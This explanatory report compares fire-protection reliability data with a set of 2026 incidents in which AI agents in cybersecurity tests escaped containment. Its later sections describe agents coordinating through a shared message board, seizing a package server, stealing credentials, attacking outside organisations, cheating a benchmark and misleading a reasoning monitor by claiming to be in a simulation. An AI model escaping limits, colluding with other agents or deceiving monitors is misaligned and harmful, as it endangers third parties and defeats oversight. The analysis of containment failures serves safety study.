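SMART may still be the better choice for a tall warehouse despite its lower availability. Chatterjee assumes that each system can handle the fire it is meant for, and compares ordinary sprinklers in low warehouses with SMART in high ones. In a high warehouse, an ordinary sprinkler might open reliably but too late. If wired SMART controlled every fire in which it operated, it would be more effective overall than ordinary sprinklers that controlled fewer than about 89% of the fires in which they opened (0.86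 ÷ 0.97). Chatterjee expects the availability figures to change in a commercial version, which might use different sensors or valves.

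## How reliable walls and fire doors are

FM Global's electronic sprinkler was less likely to be in working order than an ordinary one because it had more parts that could fail. A fire wall has no sensors, valves or pumps, so by the same reasoning it should be more reliable than either. Concrete producers similarly describe masonry as protection that lasts as long as the building and needs no routine inspection.

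The Warrington study, which used the Delphi method to collect and refine the estimates of a British panel of experts, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Milke reports that the panel put the reliability of fire-rated construction at 70% in homes, commercial buildings and institutions alike. It put sprinklers at 95% to 96% and smoke detectors at 75% to 85%.

These figures are opinions, and they seem to reflect the chance of an opening being fixed open. Frank, Spearpoint and Weddell report in *Finding the Probability of Doors Being Open Using a Continuous Position Logger* that the panel put that chance at 29%. The remaining 71% is almost exactly the reliability the panel gave the construction as a whole. Australian engineering guidelines put the reliability of a passive element such as a wall at 95%, or 90% if it has an opening with an automatic closer. A solid wall may therefore be about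 as reliable as a sprinkler system. But walls need openings for people, pipes and cables, and most of the evidence of failure concerns those openings.

### Endurance in a furnace

A fire door's rating describes its efficacy, not its reliability. Corbett's *Thoughts on Fire Doors* describes the American test. A laboratory builds the door and its frame into a wall, exposes one side to a furnace and then turns a fire hose on the assembly. The door passes if it limits the heat coming through, stays in its frame without opening gaps, and remains shut under the force of the water. Some doors are too large to test, so they get a certificate for their design and materials instead.

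The most common fire door rating in Britain is FD30, which means that the door should hold back fire for at least 30 minutes if it is shut and correctly fitted. Specification Online's *Common faults lead to fire door failure* (2017) describes how a British certification scheme burned two almost identical FD30 doors to show how quickly faults common in social housing make a door fail. One of the doors had such faults. The scheme has an interest in promoting certified doors, but it is right that a rating holds only for an installation like the one tested.

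A furnace test also follows a fixed temperature curve, which a real fire may not follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Balanced Design Concepts Workshop* (1993) describes this kind of test as the only available measure of how well compartmentation performs.

Langdon-Thomas (1963), in *Doors and Means of Escape*, observed that even doors with adequate fire resistance are useless to people escaping if someone has left them open. A closed door can help even if it has no fire rating. Frank and colleagues recount a study of 250 fires in British homes in the 1950s. In three cases, the fire stayed in a closed room and did no damage elsewhere. In another, fire spread upstairs through open doors and killed four people in two bedrooms, while two others survived in a room with its door closed. The study also found two fires in which a closed door delayed discovery.

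### What surveys of doors have found

Several surveys have examined doors in use, but they counted different things.

| Survey | Doors | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British fire brigades, published about 1970 | 91,909 | Doors propped open during a visit | 19% (or 13%) |
| Factory Mutual, early 1990s | 1,600 | Doors that failed a test | 18% (or 15%) |
| CIGNA, reported in 1996 | 805 | Doors with a fault that would stop them working properly in a fire | 41% |
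| New Zealand researchers, published in 2014 | 52 | Time that doors stood open over 180 days | 10% |
| British inspection scheme, 2021 | Over 10,000 inspections | Doors that fell short of the required standards | 75% |

*Improving the Effectiveness of the Fire-Check Door* (Thomas and Ramachandran, 1969) reports data on doors that British fire brigades recorded during inspection visits. The share of doors propped open ranged from 5% in assembly buildings to 39% in institutional ones. Frank and colleagues put the overall share at 19%. Milke gives 12,349 doors, or 13%, and attributes this to *Fire Spread Analysis of Multi-Compartment Buildings* (Dusing, Buchanan and Elms, 1979). The 13% is probably a copying or addition error, because the percentages for the eight building types give a total of about 17,800 doors, or 19%, and Milke's rates for assembly and institutional buildings match those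 in Frank and colleagues' account.

Factory Mutual, which later became FM Global, tested doors of laboratory-approved types. Milke reports that 82% of them worked, from 80% of rolling steel doors to 93% of vertical sliding ones. Frank and colleagues give a failure rate of 15% rather than the 18% implied by Milke's figure, possibly because their list of door types leaves out rolling steel. If rolling steel doors made up 60% of the sample and 85% of the others worked, the overall rate would be 82%.

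CIGNA, another insurer, had its staff examine doors in place and found more than twice as many faulty ones. One possible reason is that the Factory Mutual doors, at least those behind the 15% figure, were in walls that Factory Mutual counted on to limit its largest possible loss, so owners and insurers had good reason to look after them.

The 75% in the newest survey is the least informative about what would happen in a fire. Designing Buildings' *Fire doors fail inspections* lists excessive gaps between door and frame as the most common reason for failure (77%), followed by poor care and maintenance (54%) and problems with smoke sealing (37%). *Fire door failures and inspections* (Watkins, 2020) puts the largest acceptable gap at 4 millimetres. A door with a slightly wider gap fails inspection but would still hold back a fire much better than an open doorway.

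### Six months of door positions

An inspector who finds a door open can't tell how long it has been open. Frank and colleagues therefore attached magnetic sensors to 52 doors in 13 New Zealand hotels, apartment buildings, dormitories and rest homes, and recorded their positions for 180 days. On average, the doors were closed 90% of the time, ranging from 85% in boarding houses and dormitories to 95% in rest homes.

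Few doors were close to this average, because most were shut nearly all the time and a few stood open for long periods. The busiest door opened 51,760 times, or almost 290 times a day, but people walking through doors accounted for little of the total time that doors were open. Someone who found the few doors in a building that are habitually propped open could therefore remove most of the danger.

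The true average may be worse than 90%. The building managers knew about the sensors and may have been more careful. The researchers also left out nearly all doors with magnetic hold-open devices, because the sensors could not show whether the devices were working. In the buildings they considered, most doors on shared escape routes had these devices.

Data from actual fires are even scarcer. Frank and colleagues cite a study of large British fires in 1965 and 1966 in buildings with fire doors. Investigators knew the position of the doors in 19 of these fires, and the doors were open in five, or 26%. Open doors help a fire grow, so a study of only large fires probably overstates how often doors are open when a fire starts.

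A compartment is closed only if all of its doors are, so many compartments will be open even when each door is fairly reliable. If a compartment has five doors and each is closed 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are closed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The NIST workshop papers include an inspection of 275 Marriott hotels in 1992–93, which found at least one door blocked open or fitted with a stop to hold it open in 50 hotels, and a closed sprinkler valve for a floor or zone in only five. A hotel has far more doors than valves, and each door is a place where the barrier can fail, so these counts don't show that a single door is ten times more likely to fail than a single valve.

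### Doors that get in the way

Corbett thinks the wedge is probably the most common problem with fire doors. People wedge a door open because it obstructs them, and they soon put the wedge back if an inspector tells them to remove it. FIA's *Recent survey finds 'widespread ignorance about fire doors' in care homes* (2019) reports on a campaign survey in which 82% of current and former care home workers admitted to having deliberately kept a fire door open. A survey on the website of BREEAM, a scheme for assessing buildings, found that in British homes with self-closing doors, people at least sometimes propped open half of the doors to kitchens and living areas. These figures are consistent with the 95% for New Zealand rest homes, since someone who has propped a door open once may have done so for only ten minutes.

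Corbett's remedy is a magnetic hold-open device, which keeps the doorway clear but relies on a smoke detector to release the door. The magnet may also fail to release if the system is badly installed or maintained. Frank and colleagues mention doors that caught on a lifted carpet or an object in their path.

Figures from Tokyo give an idea of how much this reduces reliability. A paper in NIST's *Fifteenth Meeting of the UJNR Panel on Fire Research and Safety* (2000) lists reliabilities of 97% for automatically closing doors, 91% for doors with an interlocking device and 94.5% for detection systems. The paper doesn't explain the interlocking device, but it presumably links the door to the fire detection system. If an interlocked door needs both a working closer and a working detector, its reliability should be about 92% (0.97 × 0.945), close to the 91% given. The 97% for automatically closing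 doors is about the same as the paper's 97.2% for sprinklers. However, the Tokyo Fire Department set the door figures "based on investigations", and the paper gives no sample size.

The passive door is more reliable only if people don't prop it open. If the 97% doesn't already allow for wedges, and nobody wedges the interlocked doors, the advantage disappears once people prop open about 6% of the self-closing ones (0.91 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.94). At the British rate of 19%, self-closing doors would be only 79% reliable (0.81 × 0.97). According to a British standard from 2003, up to 23% of fire doors are held open by something that will not release in a fire, and 20% of the remaining hinged doors may not close properly, so as few as 62% would close (0.77 × 0.80). The door that depends on a detector may therefore be the better choice in a busy corridor.

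### Holes that nobody notices

Holes for cables and pipes need fire stopping, which means filling them with fire-resistant material. Unsealed holes are harder to notice than a propped door because they are often above a ceiling or inside a shaft. Milke cites a 1994 estimate by Spruce that puts "inadequately protected openings" in buildings at least five years old at 95%. This could mean 95% of openings, but it more plausibly means that 95% of such buildings have at least one inadequately protected opening. That would be less alarming, because the figure could be this high even if most openings were sealed well. In a building with 60 openings, if each had an independent 5% chance of being badly sealed, the chance of at least one bad seal would be 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

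One bad seal may still be enough to let a fire through. Milke also gives figures from a 1976 NFPA handbook on structural defects that helped fires to spread and cause at least $250,000 of damage. Floors and concealed spaces without fire stopping accounted for 38% of the cases, and unprotected openings in interior walls for 5%. These figures suggest that hidden gaps have contributed to more large fires than visible gaps have, but they can't be used to work out how often barriers fail, because they leave out the fires that a barrier stopped.

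Building work can also open a route around a barrier without touching it. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, spread through the building and killed 72 people. Concrete walls and floors separated the flats, and the fire plan relied on them to keep a fire in the flat where it began. But a refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the tower with combustible cladding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in its first report, in 2019, that the fire got out through the kitchen window area, climbed the cladding and entered other flats from outside. Inside, some fire doors stayed open because they had no working self-closing device. Nobody had recognised that the compartments no longer worked as intended, and for nearly two hours the fire brigade went on advising residents to stay in their flats.

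Two months later, Watkins surveyed seven 1960s towers with similar cladding, which their owner had refurbished in 2015. He could see daylight between the fire doors and their frames. When he removed the trim around the frames, he found that installers had packed the gaps behind it with pink foam that offered no fire resistance. The residents had little reason to suspect anything unless they knew what the daylight meant, because such a door opens and shuts normally.

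Barriers also deteriorate without any building work. Watkins warns that timber doors can swell in buildings left empty and unheated, as many were during the COVID-19 pandemic, and may then no longer close. An event that disables the sprinklers may damage the barriers too. A survey after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, in the same NIST volume as the Tokyo figures, found damage to 161 of 524 fire doors (31%) and 222 of 544 sprinkler systems (41%).

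A wall can stop working as a barrier without anyone noticing, so the usual argument for passive protection, that it has no moving parts to break, looks incomplete. Suppose contractors leave an unsealed hole in a wall once every 20 years on average. With yearly inspections and prompt repairs, the λ*T*/2 formula for hidden faults gives a 2.5% chance that the wall has a hole when a fire starts. Without inspections, the chance rises to 63% by the time the wall is 20 years old. A misconfigured sandbox can likewise go unnoticed as long as the agent inside it has no reason to go beyond its task.

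Better supervision can prevent many of these faults. On one care home project, Watkins found that a clerk of works, who checks the quality of construction on site, improved the installation of the doors. The carpenters fitted the doors tightly at first and made final adjustments after the timber had dried and shrunk, so the gaps stayed within the limit.

### Ninety-nine per cent in nuclear plants

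The highest estimate for barriers comes from nuclear power. Milke reports that Nowlen, Kazarians and Wyant (2001) suggested a reliability of 99% each time a fire tests a barrier. They also reviewed six fires. In three of them, fire spread through open doors or hatches, unsealed cable holes, or an unfinished seal. In another, the fire appears to have overwhelmed intact barriers. Six fires chosen because something went wrong can't establish a failure rate of one in 100, so the 99% must rest on other evidence or on judgement.

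The 99% figure may still be reasonable for nuclear plants, whose operators control building work and inspect barriers more strictly than most owners of offices or flats. This would explain much of the difference from the Warrington panel's 70%, though Frank and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have also found fire doors propped open. The materials probably matter less, since a concrete wall is much the same in a power station as in a hotel.

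### Figures from interested parties

Nobody has reliability records for walls that compare with the NFPA's for sprinklers. Bukowski, Budnick and Schemel (1999), in *Estimates of the Operational Reliability of Fire Protection Systems*, reviewed figures for detection, suppression and compartmentation, but covered compartmentation only "to a limited extent". Several of the figures for doors and openings come from a 1996 thesis, by way of Milke's lecture slides. Fire reports help little because they record how far the flames spread but not whether a wall was sound beforehand, and the fire often destroys the evidence.

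In *How Effective is a Passive Fire Protection System?*, Kelly nevertheless tried to estimate passive protection's success rate from such reports. He wrote for the National Fire Sprinkler Association, which has an interest in the answer. He looked at fires in buildings without sprinklers, leaving out those that never spread beyond an object or part of a room. For the best case, he counted all fires that stayed on the floor where they began as contained, and for the worst case, only those that stayed within the room or fire-rated compartment. This gave success rates of 30% to 72% for offices, 47% to 81% for apartments and 8% to 55% for storage buildings.

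The best case depends heavily on Kelly's guess that about half of the buildings had no passive protection. He halved the failure rate to allow for this, so for offices he must have reduced it from 56% to 28%. But the failure rate in the protected half would have been only 12% if every fire in the unprotected half had spread, and 56% if fires had spread equally often in both halves. So even if Kelly was right that half of the buildings were unprotected, the same data are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 44% to 88%.

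Concrete producers are selective in the other direction. They oppose building codes that allow thinner or fewer fire barriers in buildings with sprinklers, and they quote sprinkler failure rates of about 20% for schools and health care buildings. These rates match the NFPA data for 1989–1998 that Koffel used, which probably overstate the failure rate.

These interests have also been involved in public research. In 1992 the US Congress asked NIST to measure the reliability of detection, suppression and compartmentation, but required it to raise a quarter of the money from non-federal sources. Eight people from concrete, cement and masonry associations attended the planning workshop, along with two from the sprinkler association. The trades with a product to sell were the most likely to pay for the research, though that doesn't mean the resulting work was biased.

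Even with better data, the figures for walls and sprinklers would not be directly comparable. Kelly points out that success means something different for each, and that a fire contained by a wall usually does much more damage than one controlled by a sprinkler. Walls and sprinklers also fail differently. A closed main valve can leave a whole building without sprinklers, while a door propped open leaves one gap in a barrier that may still hold everywhere else.

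## The 2026 breaches from AI test environments

There are no records for AI agents comparable to the fire records, but in the summer of 2026 several organisations reported that agents had reached systems outside their tests and, in most cases, attacked them. All of these were cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice system. Testers usually run them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in commercial products, because they want to measure the most a model can do. Containment therefore depended almost entirely on passive limits, backed by whatever general security monitoring the tester had.

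### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the intended limits. Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection, and agents got software packages from an internal server instead of public sites. But all the agents shared that server, which could make requests to the internet and had flaws that nobody knew about until the agents found them. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent that tried to connect directly, but it then got out through the package server.

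The agents could also leave messages for one another on the server, which undermined their isolation from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

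OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use knocked out the package server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server with the known flaws blocked. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

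OpenAI's staff and tools observed the agents on all three dates, but nobody judged the problem serious enough to end the test permanently. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's live systems early on Saturday 11 July and remained active there until Monday. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to an extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

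Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals of a break-in. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the material, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

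Hugging Face's response may not have ended the attack alone. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July and does not know why. If the runs had reached a preset limit, a passive measure cut the attack short before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

A week later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems, and responders began shutting down the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, when the two companies realized they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

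OpenAI has since removed the package server from this environment. Agents in high-risk tests now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. The company has also extended monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Judging in hindsight, it says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule may matter more than the earlier warning, because the June alert also reached staff and the test continued.

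### One contractor's open connection

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three tests in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, had built all three. The test environments should have had no internet connection, and Claude's prompts stated that they had none. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open, so this passive limit was missing and the agents did not have to defeat it.

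Neither company noticed the breaches at the time. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking for incidents and stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, and it identified all three the next day. It reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

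Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the attacks, so neither ended one. An internal research model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. In another incident, a public software registry's security system removed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, but only after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone undiscovered for about seven months. The company's first search missed it by leaving out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

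Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it initially reported. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, and Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The auto mode classifier does not receive such explanations as input.

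The company has since hardened its test environments and added monitoring. Outside testers must now meet set requirements before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Meta's incident involved the same contractor and became public in the first week of August. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an outside organisation during a test because a misconfiguration at Irregular had left internet access open. The office also questioned Meta's sandboxing and its ability to detect anomalies in real time. Meta was still investigating and promised more information after its review, according to SiliconANGLE.

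Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also attacked outside systems during a test with Irregular, separately from the Hugging Face incident. Irregular emphasised that none of this was a "sandbox escape". That is accurate, but the models still broke into other organisations' systems.

### An allowlist that included GitHub

An outside tester, the American research firm Frontier Security, reported on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The firm ran the model in a sandbox built with free software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model got out of the sandbox but did not try to break into other companies' sites, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

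This sandbox did have a network limit, which blocked most of the web but allowed a short list of sites that programs need for installing packages. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* explains that the list also included GitHub, the code-hosting site, which gave the model a way to cheat on the test. The limit worked as written but, like the allowlist in Claude Cowork, it permitted more than its designers intended.

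Frontier Security called this a leak in the sandbox and also faulted the model for using it. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports AISI's reply that users of its software are responsible for the network settings. Both can be right, since a tool can let users choose their network settings and still make it easy to choose bad ones.

### Internet access by choice

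AISI had its own incident in the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

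Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and the tenth was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused. As at OpenAI, the testers had separated the agents from one another but had not closed off an outside place where agents could leave things for each other.

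No agent broke out of the virtual machines, though AISI says that none tried to. No passive control limited whom the agents could contact, and according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, nobody had told them what they were not allowed to do online.

AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised actions began on 25 July. The unusual route triggered the alert, not the attacks themselves, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It has since started building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Testers now have to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

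### The cases compared

| Case | Intended passive limit | What was missing or failed | What first noticed it | Time until noticed | What ended it | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No direct internet; packages from an internal server | Unknown flaws in the shared server | OpenAI staff in May; Hugging Face's monitoring in July | Almost none, but 54 days until OpenAI's final stop | Hugging Face's response and the end of many runs; OpenAI then shut down the test | Server removed; virtual machines; two network layers; rule to pause when in doubt |
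| Anthropic, four incidents | No internet | Connection left open at Irregular | Anthropic's search of old records | Up to seven months | No action by the testers; one model stopped itself | Live monitoring; requirements for outside testers |
| Meta | No internet | Connection left open at Irregular | Not public | Not public | Not public | Review under way in August |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Short allowlist | List included GitHub | Frontier Security, the tester | Not public | Not public | Not public |
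| AISI | Virtual machine, with internet access allowed | No limit on outside contacts | Network monitoring | Three days | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert | Finer network controls; live monitoring |

AISI took three days to notice the problem and an hour to stop it. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs almost immediately, but the company did not finally stop the test until 54 days later. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during the last nine of those days, so a firm decision to stop the test at any of the earlier alerts would probably have prevented the intrusion.

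### Misconfiguration or capability

The cases support two explanations. Testers may have made ordinary mistakes in setting up their environments, in which case better checks would have prevented the breaches. Or agents may have become capable enough to find unknown weaknesses, so that even a correctly configured environment may not contain them. The companies have an interest in which explanation people accept, because blaming a configuration mistake protects a model's reputation, while emphasising an unprecedented attack makes the security failure look less avoidable.

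Misconfiguration explains the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic says its models got in with basic techniques, and it believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Kimi K3 is further evidence that models below the top tier of capability can use an open path. In tests by the US standards institute, NIST (2026), it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable models.

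It explains the Hugging Face incident much less well. Checking the settings would not have revealed flaws that even the package server's developer did not know about. OpenAI also repaired the flaws it found on 5 July, but the repair kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. The agents also got through Hugging Face's own live defences. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent was responsible for most of the attack.

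The breach was due partly to the agents' capability and partly to OpenAI's decision to let thousands of them share a server that could contact the internet. If the server had held a fixed set of packages and had no outside connection, taking control of it would not by itself have given the agents a way out. OpenAI could have recognised this design weakness without knowing about any particular flaw. It accepts in its report that banning direct internet access is insufficient if agents can reach other services that have it.

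AISI's test fits neither explanation, since AISI intentionally gave the agents internet access and they did not need to exploit a hidden weakness. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. More capable models can therefore make an unchanged configuration dangerous.

Most of the breaches were misconfigurations. However, Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's and one of OpenAI's all involved the same contractor, so they may represent only one or two separate mistakes that affected several customers. The most damaging breach was the one in which an agent got past a limit that was actually in place.

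In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it partly withdrew this, saying that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

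The open connection was still a mistake, because a closed one would have stopped the model whether it was reckless or confused.

### Failures without a failure rate

Two of the disclosures include the total number of runs. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents it reported in July. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs led to incidents, or about one in 12. These rates don't measure how often a barrier failed, because AISI's agents had no network limit to overcome, and Anthropic's total counts runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet rather than runs in which it tested an existing limit.

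Calculating a failure rate would require counting all the serious attempts to get past a working limit, and organisations seldom publish the attempts that fail. The public would have read about the same ten breaches whether agents had made ten attempts that all succeeded or 10,000 attempts of which 9,990 were stopped. OpenAI mentions in its report on a breach that its agents tried various other attacks without success, but it probably would not have published a report if every attempt had failed.

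The number of known breaches also depends on who has looked for them. Anthropic found months-old incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and the first search missed one. AISI reviewed about 40,000 earlier transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If a company has disclosed no breaches, its limits may have held, or it may not have searched its records.

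Outside checks have so far been narrow. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, covering dates OpenAI had chosen, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. But METR studied how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI detected and investigated the incident, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. That account reflects badly on the company, which makes it more believable, though not necessarily complete.

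All of the cases also come from tests that asked agents to attack something, usually with safeguards switched off. They are therefore poor evidence of how often a coding agent would break out during ordinary work, such as fixing a checkout page, but more useful for judging whether a limit can hold against an agent that is trying hard to get past it.

The European Commission may obtain more information. Its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises an October report by Euronews. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies'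 replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Investigators could also ask for records of the attempts that the limits stopped, which the companies have had little reason to publish.

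## Whether fire statistics apply to AI agents

Without records of the attempts that limits have stopped, a company has little to go on when it decides how far to trust a sandbox or a monitor. The fire record is tempting because it is long and its figures are definite. Sprinklers are effective in about 89% of the fires large enough to open them, and the fire doors in the New Zealand study were closed 90% of the time. Borrowing such figures for agents would be reasonable if four premises held:

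1. Safeguards fail mainly because people neglect or alter them, in computing as in buildings.
2. The hazard does not seek out the weak point.
3. The hazard stays much the same over the life of the safeguard.
4. There are enough recorded demands (occasions on which the safeguard had to work) to estimate a rate.

### Neglect and alteration

When American sprinklers fail to operate, it is usually because someone has turned them off. Most of the 2026 breaches likewise involved a connection or list that people had set up wrongly. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a similar failure in the chemical industry, at the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance and flawed design had weakened them, and the plant had switched some off, including the refrigeration,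 because of economic pressure.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how the same decay could happen at an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more and more code but no more time. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so every control loosens at once. They inferred this from public documents and have not confirmed that it happens.

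One objection is that software fails differently from pumps and valves. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that fault trees and similar hardware methods assume random failures, such as a part wearing out, at a measured rate. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from a design flaw and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf concludes that the hardware methods do not suit AI systems.

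*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) answers an older version of this objection. A program with a systematic fault may fail every time it receives a certain input, but its owner doesn't know when that input will arrive, so the failures still have a rate. Fire records also avoid much of Khlaaf's criticism because they count every fire in which the sprinklers failed, including those where someone had closed a valve. Her objection therefore applies much more to a fault tree built from component failure rates than to a count of real outcomes.

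Software failures cluster more than sprinkler failures. If each of 100 hotels has a 5% chance of a closed sprinkler valve, about five hotels will lack working sprinklers on a typical day. If a company runs 100 agents in identical sandboxes, and their shared configuration has a 5% chance of containing a hole, usually none of the sandboxes has the hole, but one time in 20 all of them do. The average number of failures is five in both cases. An insurer with many such customers could use that average, but it would be a poor guide to the company's own worst case.

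### Ten doors

Suppose that a building has ten fire doors, each closed 90% of the time, independently of the others. A fire that meets one door at random finds it closed in 90% of cases. An intruder who can try every door gets through unless all ten are closed, and the probability of that is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Even an intruder who gives up early does much better than the fire.

| Doors tried | Chance that all are closed |
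|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |

The contrast is less sharp in a real building, because a fire that fills a large compartment reaches all of its doors and has the same chance of getting through as the intruder. But the fire has to spread to reach them, whereas an agent with a shell can try one network connection after another in seconds. One of OpenAI's agents did something like this when it found direct connections blocked and then got out through the package server.

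To stop the persistent intruder 90% of the time, each of the ten doors would have to be closed about 99% of the time. Removing doors also helps. If each door is closed 90% of the time, going from ten doors to three raises the chance that all are closed from 35% to 73%. A fire that meets one door at random has a 90% chance of finding it closed in either case, so average door reliability doesn't reflect the benefit of removing doors.

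An average of 90% closed is also compatible with anything from 0% to 90% protection against an intruder who tries every door, depending on how the open time is distributed. If one of ten doors is always wedged open and the other nine are always shut, the intruder always gets through. If all ten open and close together, the intruder fails 90% of the time. The New Zealand doors were closer to the first case, since a few stood open for long periods and most were nearly always shut.

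### Risk analysis against an opponent

Analysts of terrorism have argued over this problem for years. Several methods for protecting American infrastructure estimated risk by multiplying the threat (the probability of an attack), the vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and the consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between these quantities. Suppose a building has ten doors, each open a tenth of the time independently of the others, and an intruder tries each door a tenth of the time. Multiplying these two probabilities for each door and adding the results gives a 10% chance of a break-in. If the intruder picks whichever door is open, the averages stay the same, but the true chance is 65%.

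*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that the mistake can also lead a defender to protect the wrong thing. In its example, an attacker can choose attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

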